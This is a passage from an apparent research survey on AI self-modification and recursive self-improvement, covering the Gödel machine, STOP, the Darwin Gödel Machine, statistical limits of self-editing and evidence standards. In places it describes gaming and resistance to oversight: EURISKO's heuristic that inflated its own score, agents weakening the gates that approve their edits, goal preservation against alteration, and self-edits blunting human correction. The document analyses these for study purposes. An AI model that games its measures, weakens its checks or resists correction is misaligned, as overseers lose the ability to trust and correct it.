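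Developers have to choose the weights for combining measures before seeing the results, because otherwise they can usually find a set that shows an improvement. Some measures are also poorly suited to averaging. Bai and colleagues decided in advance that a robot program had to succeed in at least 95 per cent of its runs, without a single safety abort. On their hardest task, every attempt produced a program that succeeded in between 78 and 95 of 100 runs, with between 3 and 16 aborts. None of the programs qualified, because no number of extra successes could make up for an abort.

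## Testing whether a system has changed its own design

A benchmark score can't show whether a system has redesigned itself, so the evidence has to come from comparing the system before and after the change:

1. Save two complete copies of the system, one from before and one from after, including its weights, prompts, memory, tools, control code and training scripts.
2. List the parts that differ, and find out who edited each one.
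3. For each part that the system itself edited, ask whether the part governs how the system works or learns, or only stores something it has learned.

The first two steps are mostly record-keeping. The third is harder because comparing files shows which text changed but not what the text does. Koch proposes a transfer test for this step. A system that has only changed something it learned should still learn new tasks in roughly the same way as before, while one that has changed its learning procedure should show a different pattern of learning across several unrelated tasks.

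Suppose a tester compares three versions of a coding agent: the original; version A, which has added notes on date-handling bugs; and version B, which has rewritten its procedure for deciding what to note. The tester gives each version 20 practice examples from each of three unfamiliar families of bugs. Before practice, all versions repair about 10 per cent of the new bugs. Afterwards, in every family, the original and version A repair about 30 per cent, while version B repairs 45 per cent. These hypothetical results would indicate that only version B had changed how it learns.

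Learning curves would not show some design changes. If the agent adds a step to its control loop in which it asks permission before deleting a file, it works differently on many tasks but may learn at the same speed. The tester therefore also has to compare what the two versions do, step by step, on the same new tasks.

### Koch's four targets

Koch classifies changes by the deepest thing they reach. The examples below apply the classification to the coding agent.

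| Target | Example | Self-modification as defined here? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent repairs a bug and keeps nothing from it | No |
| A low-level rule | A fixed training procedure adjusts the agent's weights | No, this is learning |
| A control rule, or the mechanism that changes other rules | The agent rewrites its control loop or its training procedure | Yes |
| The evaluation criterion | The agent replaces the standard by which it accepts changes | Yes |

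Koch would call the second case local self-modification if the training procedure is inside the system boundary. The definition here is narrower because, under Koch's, every neural network that trains with a built-in optimiser would count as redesigning itself.

Koch knows of no uncontroversial current example of the fourth target. When developers retrain a model with a new reward function, they revise the criterion from outside. There is also a logical difficulty, because a system needs some criterion for approving a change of criterion. If it uses the old criterion, the new one rests on the old. If it uses a third, someone has to explain what gives that one its authority. A software system can test a new criterion in an isolated copy of itself, but it still has to judge the copy by a criterion it already has.

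### Five axes of change

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide the design more finely. They describe a learner at time t as

s(t) = ⟨A(t), H(t), Z(t), F(t), M(t)⟩

| Axis | What it covers | Possible edit by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A, algorithmic | Rules and schedules for updating | Switch to a different optimiser when it trains |
| H, representational | The family of functions the system can express | Add a searchable store of code templates |
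| Z, architectural | How information flows between parts | Add a planner or a verifier |
| F, substrate | The computing environment and the kind of memory | Move to a different execution environment |
| M, metacognitive | The rule for choosing and approving edits | Change which edits are worth trying |

The axes overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that an architecture (Z) affects what a system can learn only through the functions it makes available (H), so Z can be treated as part of H. They keep the two separate because engineers usually change the functions by changing the architecture.

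The list also omits the agent's utility, the number it tries to raise, which this framework treats as separate and fixed. An agent that replaced its own objective would have changed its design, but the change would not appear in any of the five letters.

### Weights, prompts and memories

Updating weights under a fixed rule is learning, not a change of design. This is true even of SEAL, where the model writes its own training text, because the model does not change the human-written scripts that turn that text into new weights. The five axes lead to the same classification, since training under a fixed rule only selects a different function from the same family.

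A network whose weights contain its learning rule is an exception. Ren and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's self-referential weight matrices of 1993, in which a network receives its errors or rewards as inputs and learns to modify its own weights. One change can affect how the next happens, so the network can alter its learning rule without altering any code. A recurrent network such as RL², by contrast, adapts using a procedure that stays fixed during the task.

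Whether a system that edits its prompt has changed its own design depends on what the new text does. The line "This project stores dates in UTC" records a fact about one project. The line "Write a failing test before attempting any repair" sets a rule for every repair, which an engineer could have put in the control code instead. By the functional standard used for OpenCog's two inference processes, only the second edit is self-modification.

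Saving a memory usually counts as learning, for the same reason. A note that one customer prefers short answers doesn't change the design, but a standing instruction about which memories to trust can change how the agent uses all the others. Wang and colleagues list retrieval memories under H, as a change in what the system can express. That classification fits adding or enlarging a memory store better than adding a note to an existing one.

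Some researchers define self-modification much more broadly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort systems by the layer they modify: prompt or context, memory or skills, weights, and scaffold code. They call all four self-modification, including cases where a model criticises its own draft and tries again. When the term is used this broadly, readers learn very little from it unless the writer also names the layer.

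The timing of the comparison also matters. Niu and colleagues distinguish improvements that take effect while a system is in use from those that come from a later, offline training run. If a developer collects an agent's records and trains its successor on them months afterwards, copies of the agent from the start and end of its deployment may be identical.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program AM (the Automated Mathematician) used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose and evaluate mathematical concepts. Ren and colleagues explain that his later program, EURISKO, represented the heuristics themselves as objects in the programming language Lisp, so one heuristic could work on another as AM's heuristics worked on concepts.

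This reaches Koch's third target, because the heuristics determined how the program searched. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described using the program to design a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. He reviewed its results between runs and discarded the unpromising ones. He credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

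His account also shows why his judgement mattered. EURISKO gave each heuristic a score for its worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon had nearly the highest score possible because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. The program had changed its own rules and the change scored very well on its internal measure, but a person had to inspect the new rule to see that it was worthless.

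EURISKO clearly modified itself, but whether it improved itself is less clear, because Lenat's selection was part of the process that produced the gains.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, replaces this kind of human judgement with mathematical proof. The machine contains a program that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its utility function and its own initial code. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that

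expected utility of making the rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

The machine makes the rewrite only when it has found such a proof. The right-hand side includes any better rewrites that further searching might find, so a proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. A rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine that works on realistic problems. One obstacle is the size of the search. Yampolskiy describes the basic approach as considering every string of source code up to some length and selecting one that provably improves the system. This is theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible, because even an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10⁶⁵ strings of 50 symbols.

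The other obstacle is that the proof may not exist. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and what else the agent has to work with, so a tool that helps in one setup may hinder an agent in another. No available set of axioms describes a large neural network and its users well enough to prove whether the tool helps. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also show, within their formal model, that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

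*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states that no feasible implementation of the Gödel machine was found until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the agents that followed dropped the machine's requirement of proof, so they are better described as its successors than as implementations of it.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had already worked on a less demanding alternative, the success-story algorithm, which Ren and colleagues place among the early methods of incremental self-improvement. It let a system modify its policy and later undo changes that had not helped it accumulate reward faster. Most current systems also evaluate changes by their results.

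### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) applies the idea to a program that calls a language model. An "improver" is a program that takes a scoring function, a candidate solution and a language model L, and tries to return a better solution. People write the first improver, I(0). An improver is itself a program, so it can also take its own code as the solution to improve:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

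The new scoring function, û, is called the "meta-utility". It measures how well an improver improves the solutions to other tasks, on the reasoning that an improver that does well on other programs may also do well on itself.

The improver changes its own control code, so this is self-modification at Koch's third target. The language model L, the scoring function û and the tasks behind û stay fixed. With GPT-4 as L, the improvers got better on average over successive rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. Non-trivial improvements were less frequent when the improver received only an English description of û instead of its source code.

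### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine has no separate improver. The same coding agent works on programming tasks and edits its own code, and the system keeps an archive of the versions it has produced. The archive begins with one agent, and each round has four steps:

1. A fixed program selects a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do agents with few children, but every agent has some chance.
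2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own codebase, which produces a child.
4. The fixed program tests the child on coding tasks. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The first agent could do little besides run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Over 80 rounds, its descendants gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing particular strings. They also gained a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best one. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, did not change.

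On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, so the gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller. Some of that smaller gain may come from extra computation, since the later agents make several attempts at each task.

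Zhang and colleagues also moved the evolved scaffold to other models, as in the transplant step of the reset test. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one, while o3-mini went from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The improvement therefore lies in the scaffold, although the size of the gain depends on the model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, a difference that could be chance on a test of a few hundred tasks.

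Two ablations, or experiments that remove one component, tested the loop. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so later agents' gains in coding did not improve the editing. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited the latest version that could still edit code, so a bad edit made later improvements harder to reach. The full system did better than both on each benchmark. Its best agent on SWE-bench descended from versions at rounds 4 and 56 that had scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded those versions.

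The agents could edit their tools, prompts and workflow, but people had fixed four other parts:

- the weights of the underlying model
- the archive and its rules of admission
- the procedure for choosing parents
- the benchmark that supplied the scores

Koch therefore treats the system as a case of structural change with an external criterion. On the five axes, most of its edits fall under H and Z. The agent played a small role in M by proposing its own next feature, but it could not change the rest of M. Zhang and colleagues write that agents could in principle rewrite the scripts that train their models, but they left this for future work because of the cost. Even without this step, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the later Hyperagents also made the modification procedure editable.

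### Self-modification without improvement

Yampolskiy's example of modification without improvement is the self-disguising virus, which comes in several kinds. A polymorphic virus encrypts its main code with a different key in each copy, so a scanner that looks for a known sequence of bytes doesn't find it. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own instructions, for instance by replacing "multiply by two" with "add the number to itself" or by inserting instructions that have no effect.

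Comparing the files would show that almost everything in such a virus had changed, but comparing behaviour would show no difference, so the design has hardly changed. Whether the virus has improved depends on the measure, because the new copy is better than the old one only at escaping detection, though that may be all its author wanted.

Harmful edits are a clearer case, since they change the design and make it worse. Examples include the GPT-3.5 version of STOP and the weaker children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. Koch observes that edits to deeper parts of a system have wider effects. A bad change to a low-level rule may spoil one skill, while one to the mechanism that revises rules can also damage the system's ability to notice and repair the mistake.

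The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this danger because its fixed outer program discards any child that can no longer edit code. An agent that edits its only copy in place has no such protection. Koch mentions three precautions: analysing the new code without running it, running it in an isolated environment, and predicting its effects with a model. All three work only if a person or some part of the system judges the results correctly.

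### When self-modification undermines learning

An edit can also improve performance today and make the system worse at learning tomorrow. Wang and colleagues study this with the mathematics of learning from samples. In their setting, a learner sees m examples from an unknown source and picks a function h from a family H. R(h) is the function's true error rate, the share of new examples from the same source that it would get wrong. The standard guarantee, called PAC learnability ("probably approximately correct"), is that with enough examples the learner will, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick a function ĥ with

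R(ĥ) ≤ (lowest R(h) in H) + ε

The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ, but it must work for every possible source of data.

Whether this guarantee holds depends on the family's capacity, which Wang and colleagues measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Their example is a learner that separates points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials up to degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so with degree 9 the learner can fit any labels on ten examples, including the results of ten coin tosses. Its error on the examples would be zero, but its true error on further tosses would still be 50 per cent.

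A learner could raise the degree of its polynomial by one whenever that improves its fit to the examples. Each step looks reasonable, but if nothing limits the degree, the learner's capacity can grow beyond what the data can support. A good fit is then no longer evidence of a low true error.

For their general result, Wang and colleagues combine all the families of functions the system could reach through its own edits into one family, the "policy-reachable envelope". They prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if this envelope has a finite VC dimension.

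Limiting the family of functions in each version of an agent isn't enough, because the agent can also fit examples by choosing between versions. Suppose each version contains just one fixed function, and so has a VC dimension of zero. If the agent can choose among versions that together contain every possible function, it can still find one that fits any set of examples perfectly.

Once a system's capacity is infinite, changing its learning algorithm can't restore the guarantee that it can learn. Changing its substrate, the machine it runs on, can remove that guarantee even when capacity is finite. Wang and colleagues show that a system that moves to a machine with fixed, finite memory may lose the ability to learn a simple cut-off, such as "all whole numbers above k", when k can be arbitrarily large.

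### The two conditions for accepting an edit

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept an edit only if it passes two gates. The validation gate uses a separate set of n examples that played no part in training. If V(h) is the error rate of h on this set, the new version must satisfy

V(new) ≤ V(old) − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is a margin for sampling error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Under the capacity gate, every function the new version can express must belong to a reference family with a VC dimension of at most K, chosen before anyone looks at the validation results.

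Suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point, and the old version's validation error is 30 per cent. The new version's validation error must then be 25 per cent or lower. With high probability, each validation error is within 2 points of the true error, so the old version's true error is at least 28 per cent and the new version's is at most 27 per cent. The edit has therefore reduced the true error by at least 1 point.

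The capacity gate is what makes the 2-point margin trustworthy. The margin has to hold for every function in the reference family at once, and its size is roughly

ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) ÷ n)

Because the guarantee covers the whole reference family, the system can use the same validation set for many edits without invalidating the result. An ordinary benchmark does not provide this guarantee if developers repeatedly use it to pick the best-scoring version. The gates also limit how many improvements the system can make. If the true error starts at 30 per cent and the best function in the reference family has an error of 10 per cent, the system can accept at most 20 edits that each reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point.

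The rule requires a lot of validation data. Ignoring the constant in the formula, a family with K = 100 and a 5 per cent chance of failure needs about 257,000 validation examples for a 2-point margin. Wang and colleagues mention one capacity bound for a common type of neural network that grows with W log W, where W is the number of parameters. For 7 billion parameters, that would require around 400 trillion examples. The rule is usable for small models, but this version of it would reject nearly every edit to a large language model.

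Current agents violate the theorem's assumptions in other ways. The theorem assumes that examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, but a coding agent meets different bugs as projects change. It assumes that the system changes one axis at a time unless someone defines a joint envelope, but a coding agent may edit its tools and memory together. It also assumes that the system makes an edit only after proving that the edit will immediately raise its utility, which a coding agent does not do. The Darwin Gödel Machine has neither gate, since it admits children with lower scores and sets no limit on capacity.

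Learning can also succeed without a guarantee, because the theorem concerns the worst possible source of data. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that standard image networks could memorise completely random labels, yet perform well on new images when trained with the true ones. Capacity alone therefore predicts little about how a large network will do on ordinary data. The theorem is most useful as a warning that a series of edits, each sensible on its own, can weaken the evidence for each later edit.

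*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the warning to human correction. Developers correct a model with a limited number of examples or ratings. If the model's edits to itself have greatly enlarged what it can express, it may satisfy those examples without generalising from them, which makes the correction less effective. This is an inference from the theorem, with the same limits.

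The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates, a requirement Wang and colleagues call gate integrity. An agent that can edit the rule for approving its edits may have reason to weaken that rule, because a weaker one allows more changes that raise the agent's utility. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too, and so on. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the rule fixed, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the limit on capacity, but they do not claim to have solved this regress.

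### Reasons to change a design, or to protect it

An agent may have reasons other than performance to change or protect its design. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that most goal-directed systems would try to preserve their goals. He imagined someone altering the goals of a book-loving agent so that it would enjoy burning books. That future is terrible by the agent's present goals, so it has reason to prevent the change. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose goals refer to their own content, or one that could gain an advantage over others by visibly changing its goals.

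The argument concerns goals, and a system may treat other parts of its design differently. Yampolskiy thinks an AI that becomes more rational would probably remove constraints its programmers had added, much as a person tries to correct a bias. He would like a proof that the AI's goals survive each rewrite. Such a proof applies only to particular source code, so someone would have to redo it after every change, though he suspects this is easier when the change is small.

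*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) examines idealised agents that can rewrite their own code in an environment that can read that code. In its "Simpleton Gambit", the environment offers an agent a benefit if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same action. A perfectly rational agent that maximises reward accepts if the promised reward is high enough, even though this destroys its intelligence. An agent that seeks knowledge refuses, because the simpleton would never learn anything new.

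Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, traced such differences to how an agent evaluates its future. They distinguished three kinds of value function:

- A hedonistic value function scores each future by the goals the agent will have at that time.
- An ignorant value function uses the agent's current goals but ignores the effect of a self-modification on its later behaviour.
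- A realistic value function uses the current goals and correctly predicts how the modified agent would behave.

For example, an agent whose goal is to repair bugs might have an expected reward of 0.8 points a day for the next ten days. It could rewrite that goal so that it receives a full point every day for doing nothing.

| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What the agent does |
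|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Is indifferent, so any small benefit or accident decides |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

Omohundro's argument therefore holds for the realistic agent. It fails for the hedonistic agent, which gives up its goal deliberately, and for the ignorant agent, which may lose its goal without having taken that loss into account. Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify does not harm an agent with a realistic value function, provided it always chooses the best available action.

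That condition is demanding. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents that make mistakes. At each step, the agent also chooses which policy to follow next, and it can modify itself without limit. If it sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one, the harm can grow exponentially over time, because a mistaken modification may make later mistakes more serious.

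This analysis also assumes that modifications matter only through the actions they lead to, so the environment doesn't react to the rewriting itself and the agent doesn't value it for its own sake. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption because the environment rewards the agent for changing its code. Ordinary deployment can break it too, if the operators read an agent's edits and shut the agent down when they dislike one.

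Current language-model agents match these theoretical models only loosely. Their developers train them to produce certain behaviour, and nobody has shown that they contain a single utility function or compare whole futures by it. They also often make mistakes, so the reassuring theorem about perfectly rational agents doesn't apply to them. The result about imperfect agents comes closer, but it assumes that agents can modify themselves without limit, whereas the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit only their own Python code.

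## Testing whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A system can improve itself many times without getting better at improving itself. For example, a coding agent that adds a useful note to its memory every night, using the same procedure each time, may keep performing better for a year. The process becomes recursive only if an earlier change helps the agent make later improvements, as a note on how to write better notes might.

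Repeated improvement can stall, as it did with Yampolskiy's compiler. Its speed rose by 20 per cent and then by 3 per cent, making it about 1.24 times as fast as at the start (1.2 × 1.03), and further passes soon added nothing.

### How gains shrink or grow

A simple way to describe such a series is to suppose that each gain is r times the one before. If the first gain is g, the total after n rounds, for any r other than 1, is

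g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With a first gain of 10 points, small differences in r have large effects.

| r | First three gains | Total after ten rounds | If the rounds continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | Just under 20 | The total approaches 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | The total grows by 10 each round |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4 | About 260 | The total grows faster every round |

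The compiler's first two gains correspond to an r of 0.15.

The value of r alone can't establish recursion, because different causes can produce the same series of gains. Suppose each gain is proportional to the improver's skill multiplied by the ease of the remaining improvements. If skill rises by 20 per cent each round while ease halves, r is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the gains shrink even though the system is getting better at improving itself. Conversely, an improver that never changes could produce an r of 1.2 if its developers kept giving it more computing power.

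Something like the first case has probably occurred. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* includes a system, ECG-RSI, whose gains on seven external benchmarks fell from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38 over three rounds. Judged by r, the process had nearly stopped. Yet with equal budgets, a run that let the system keep revising its procedure for producing training data did better than one that fixed the procedure after the first round.

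### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" implies a high r. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind.

The conclusion also requires an assumption about how much each machine improves on the one that designed it. If the machines' abilities were 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, each would be better than the last, but none would reach 120. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If every machine could design a successor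 10 per cent more capable than itself, the 25th successor would be more than ten times as capable as the first machine (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8).

Yampolskiy lists several reasons to doubt that such a process could continue. Physics limits how much computation any amount of matter can perform. Some tasks have a best possible solution, so a program that plays checkers perfectly can't improve. No amount of intelligence can solve certain other problems. These limits are real, but they mostly concern where growth would end. Yampolskiy says computers are obviously far from the limits set by the available matter, so knowing those limits doesn't help much in determining whether r is above or below 1 today.

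A more serious objection is that research gets harder as it advances. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that continued progress in ordinary research takes more and more human effort, citing 2020 work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find. A machine 10 per cent better at research might then need all of that extra ability just to match its predecessor's progress.

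Whether this defeats the proportionality thesis depends on which effect is larger. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the balance with a "reproduction number", by analogy with the spread of a disease:

R = χa ÷ σ

All three terms describe what follows from a small advance in AI's ability to do research:

- a is the proportional rise in later research productivity if nothing gets in the way.
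- χ (chi) is the share of that rise that survives testing, training and deployment.
- σ (sigma) is the proportional fall in productivity because the easier discoveries have gone.

Suppose an advance could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, but only half of that gain, 3 per cent, reaches the next system. If it also makes further progress 2 per cent harder, R is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and the advance's effects grow from one development cycle to the next. If it makes further progress 4 per cent harder, R is 0.75 and the effects fade. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold from economic measures of how strongly research output responds to its inputs.

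This ratio, R, does not measure the overall pace of research. A company that doubles its staff and computing power may progress much faster even if R stays below 1, and progress may not visibly speed up until some time after R passes 1. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying process.

The model also puts a limit on how fast an explosion could be. An advance helps only once it is part of a working successor. If that takes a time τ, the advance's effects can't grow at a rate above ln R ÷ τ. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effects would take at least 1.9 years to double, however quickly the researchers worked in between.

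R also doesn't have to stay above 1. In one version of the model, σ equals 2 ÷ (1 − x), where x runs from 0, the present, to 1, the limit of current research methods. If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5, drops to 1 a third of the way to the limit and reaches 0.75 halfway. Progress would amplify itself only for a while, unless a scientific breakthrough moved the limit. Burtsev's own scenarios use illustrative numbers and are not forecasts, so the model clarifies the dispute about Chalmers's thesis but does not settle it. People who disagree about an explosion mostly disagree about how large a, χ and σ are and how long they will keep those values.

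A different objection is that progress also depends on slow processes outside the laboratory. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), quotes Anthropic's post *When AI Builds Itself*, which says that more intelligence can't reveal, for example, what a drug does over decades of use. Anthropic expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people feel. These bottlenecks limit the effects of recursive self-improvement more than the process itself, since an AI company can build a better model without waiting for a drug trial. But the process has slow steps of its own, such as long training runs.

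### Comparing the old improver with the new one

The most direct way to find out whether a system has become better at improving itself is to give its old and new improvers the same job. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls this a swap test:

1. Make identical copies of one learner, including its weights, memory and tools.
2. Let the old improver work on some copies and the new improver on the others, with equal budgets.
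3. Test the resulting learners on tasks that neither improver has used.
4. Repeat the comparison, ideally from several different starting learners.

Suppose a coding agent repairs 40 per cent of fresh bugs at first, 46 per cent after one round of improvement and 50 per cent after two (the figures are invented). Between the rounds, it also revises its improver. The revision makes the improver better, and the gain falls from 6 points to 4 only because the agent is already better and harder to improve. A tester can show this by giving the new improver a copy of the original agent and the budget of the first round. The new improver raises that copy to 50 per cent, a gain of 10 points, compared with 6 for the old one.

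The audit proves a general version of this point. If each improver works only on the learner it came with, no number of runs can separate the effect of the improver from the effect of the starting point. Matching the starting scores doesn't solve the problem. In the audit's example, two systems both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. A tester who gave the first system to the old improver and the second to the new one would find a large difference between two equally good improvers.

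Han and colleagues specify that when the learner is a robot, both copies must start with the same policy, memory and normalisation statistics (the figures a network uses to scale its inputs). The update code, the improver's own parameters and any memory about how to improve move with the improver. Han and colleagues also propose two versions of the comparison. If both improvers receive the same recorded experience, a difference in results reflects how well each one uses it. If each improver collects its own experience, the difference also reflects how well it chooses what to practise.

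A common substitute compares a full run in which the improver may change with one in which it is frozen. This tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over the whole run. But the two runs soon produce different learners, so the comparison doesn't show that the later improver would beat the earlier one if both started from the same learner.

A swap test also measures only one step. To show that improvement compounds, a researcher would have to repeat the test with successive improvers and find that the advantage grows. Even if a system becomes better at improving itself, it uses more computing power overall if finding the better improver takes more than that improver ever saves.

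### Four levels of evidence

The swap test is the highest of Han and colleagues' four levels of evidence. L0 and L1 appeared earlier, in the discussion of the reset test.

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Adaptation within a task | Feedback helps the current attempt, and the change disappears at the reset | It reads an error message and corrects its repair |
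| L1 | Lasting gain in capability | Later, independent attempts benefit | It repairs more new bugs after a reset |
| L2 | Inherited change of process | The system revises part of its improver, keeps the revision and uses it in later updates | It rewrites how it chooses practice bugs, then trains with the new method |
| L3 | Verified gain in the improver | From the same learner, with matched resources, the revised improver yields larger gains on independent tests | Copies of one agent improve more with the new method than with the old one |

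Han and colleagues' lower bar for the word "recursive" corresponds to L2, while the definition in this report requires what L3 tests.

The levels grade the evidence for a claim, not how advanced or independent the system is. Han and colleagues contrast them with the levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, another survey of the field, which classifies systems by autonomy. A system that revises its own training program without human help may have only L2 evidence. Engineers who approve every step their system takes could still produce L3 evidence if they run the comparison properly.

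### What published studies test

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (October 2026) measured how often researchers run such tests. It collected 173 papers whose title or abstract used "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of these, 114 reported results from running an improvement loop, and 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

| Reported evidence | Studies |
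|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 81 of 90 |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 |
| At least two runs of the whole loop, each with an independent test | 20 of 90 |
| Swap test with equal budgets, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 |

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of those. But seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine made some other comparison, such as with a different method, and three ran a swap test without stating that the budgets were equal.

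The four swap tests with equal budgets are the best published evidence in the audit for recursion in the strict sense, but their results are uneven. MetaRSI made two copies of one released system. Its original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and its revised improver added 7.2 points to the other. In a system called Sivia, the learned procedure for updating a skill also did better than the initial procedure. STOP's result was mixed because it depended on the language model. In a system called MASS, a later version of the model was better at optimising the agent's workflow, but one of the two outside judges had also generated the practice tasks, and results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

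The audit's figures are approximate. An AI assistant first classified every study, and an independent person then classified a random sample of 30. A third reader, who did not know which classifications were the AI's, agreed with the person in 174 of the 177 cases where the two differed. In the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, including some that used the term only as motivation, 41 per cent had tests fully separate from selection and 14 per cent had independently tested reruns. The table therefore probably somewhat overstates the quality of the evidence. The figure of four is more reliable because a person who had not seen the earlier classifications separately checked the comparisons of improvers.

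The small number of reruns matters because selection alone can produce what looks like a series of improvements. Suppose a loop scores 99 proposed changes, none of which is better than the original, and accepts each one whose noisy score sets a new record. By the audit's calculation, the loop would accept 4.2 changes on average, and the reported score would rise each time.

### Systems that revise their improver

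Research on self-improving coding agents began with the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, reasoned that this follows because an agent edits its own code by programming. If this were true, researchers would not need to test separately whether the agent had become better at improving itself.

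Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether agents that score well on benchmarks go on to produce better agents, and found only a weak relationship. Two earlier systems had chosen which agent to develop further using measures based on the agents' own benchmark performance. The correlations between these measures and how well the agents' descendants eventually did ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. Some high-scoring agents produced poor descendants, and some mediocre agents produced successful ones.

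Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, the group that consists of the agent and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the clade has passed:

clade score = tests passed by the clade ÷ tests attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests but its descendants pass only 30 of 80, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its descendants pass 51 of 80. A itself scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its descendants) scores 42 per cent and B's scores 60 per cent, so the system is more likely to develop B further. The system also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one again, which saves effort on agents that look unpromising.

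The clade estimate correlated with descendants' success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent reached 56.67 per cent, compared with 53.33 and 50 per cent for the two earlier systems, with less than half the computing time. One of the earlier systems failed repeatedly after using 45 per cent of its budget, so that comparison isn't entirely fair.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. One assumption is that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system only estimates that value from a limited number of tests.

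An agent that starts out strong can get a high clade score even if it is no better than others at making changes, because its descendants will tend to be strong too. The agents can change how they edit code, but the search procedure that selects, tests and develops them stays fixed. The results also may not carry over to other tasks. In a comparison made for a later system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, the scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved lost 3.4 points on an unfamiliar benchmark, according to the audit.

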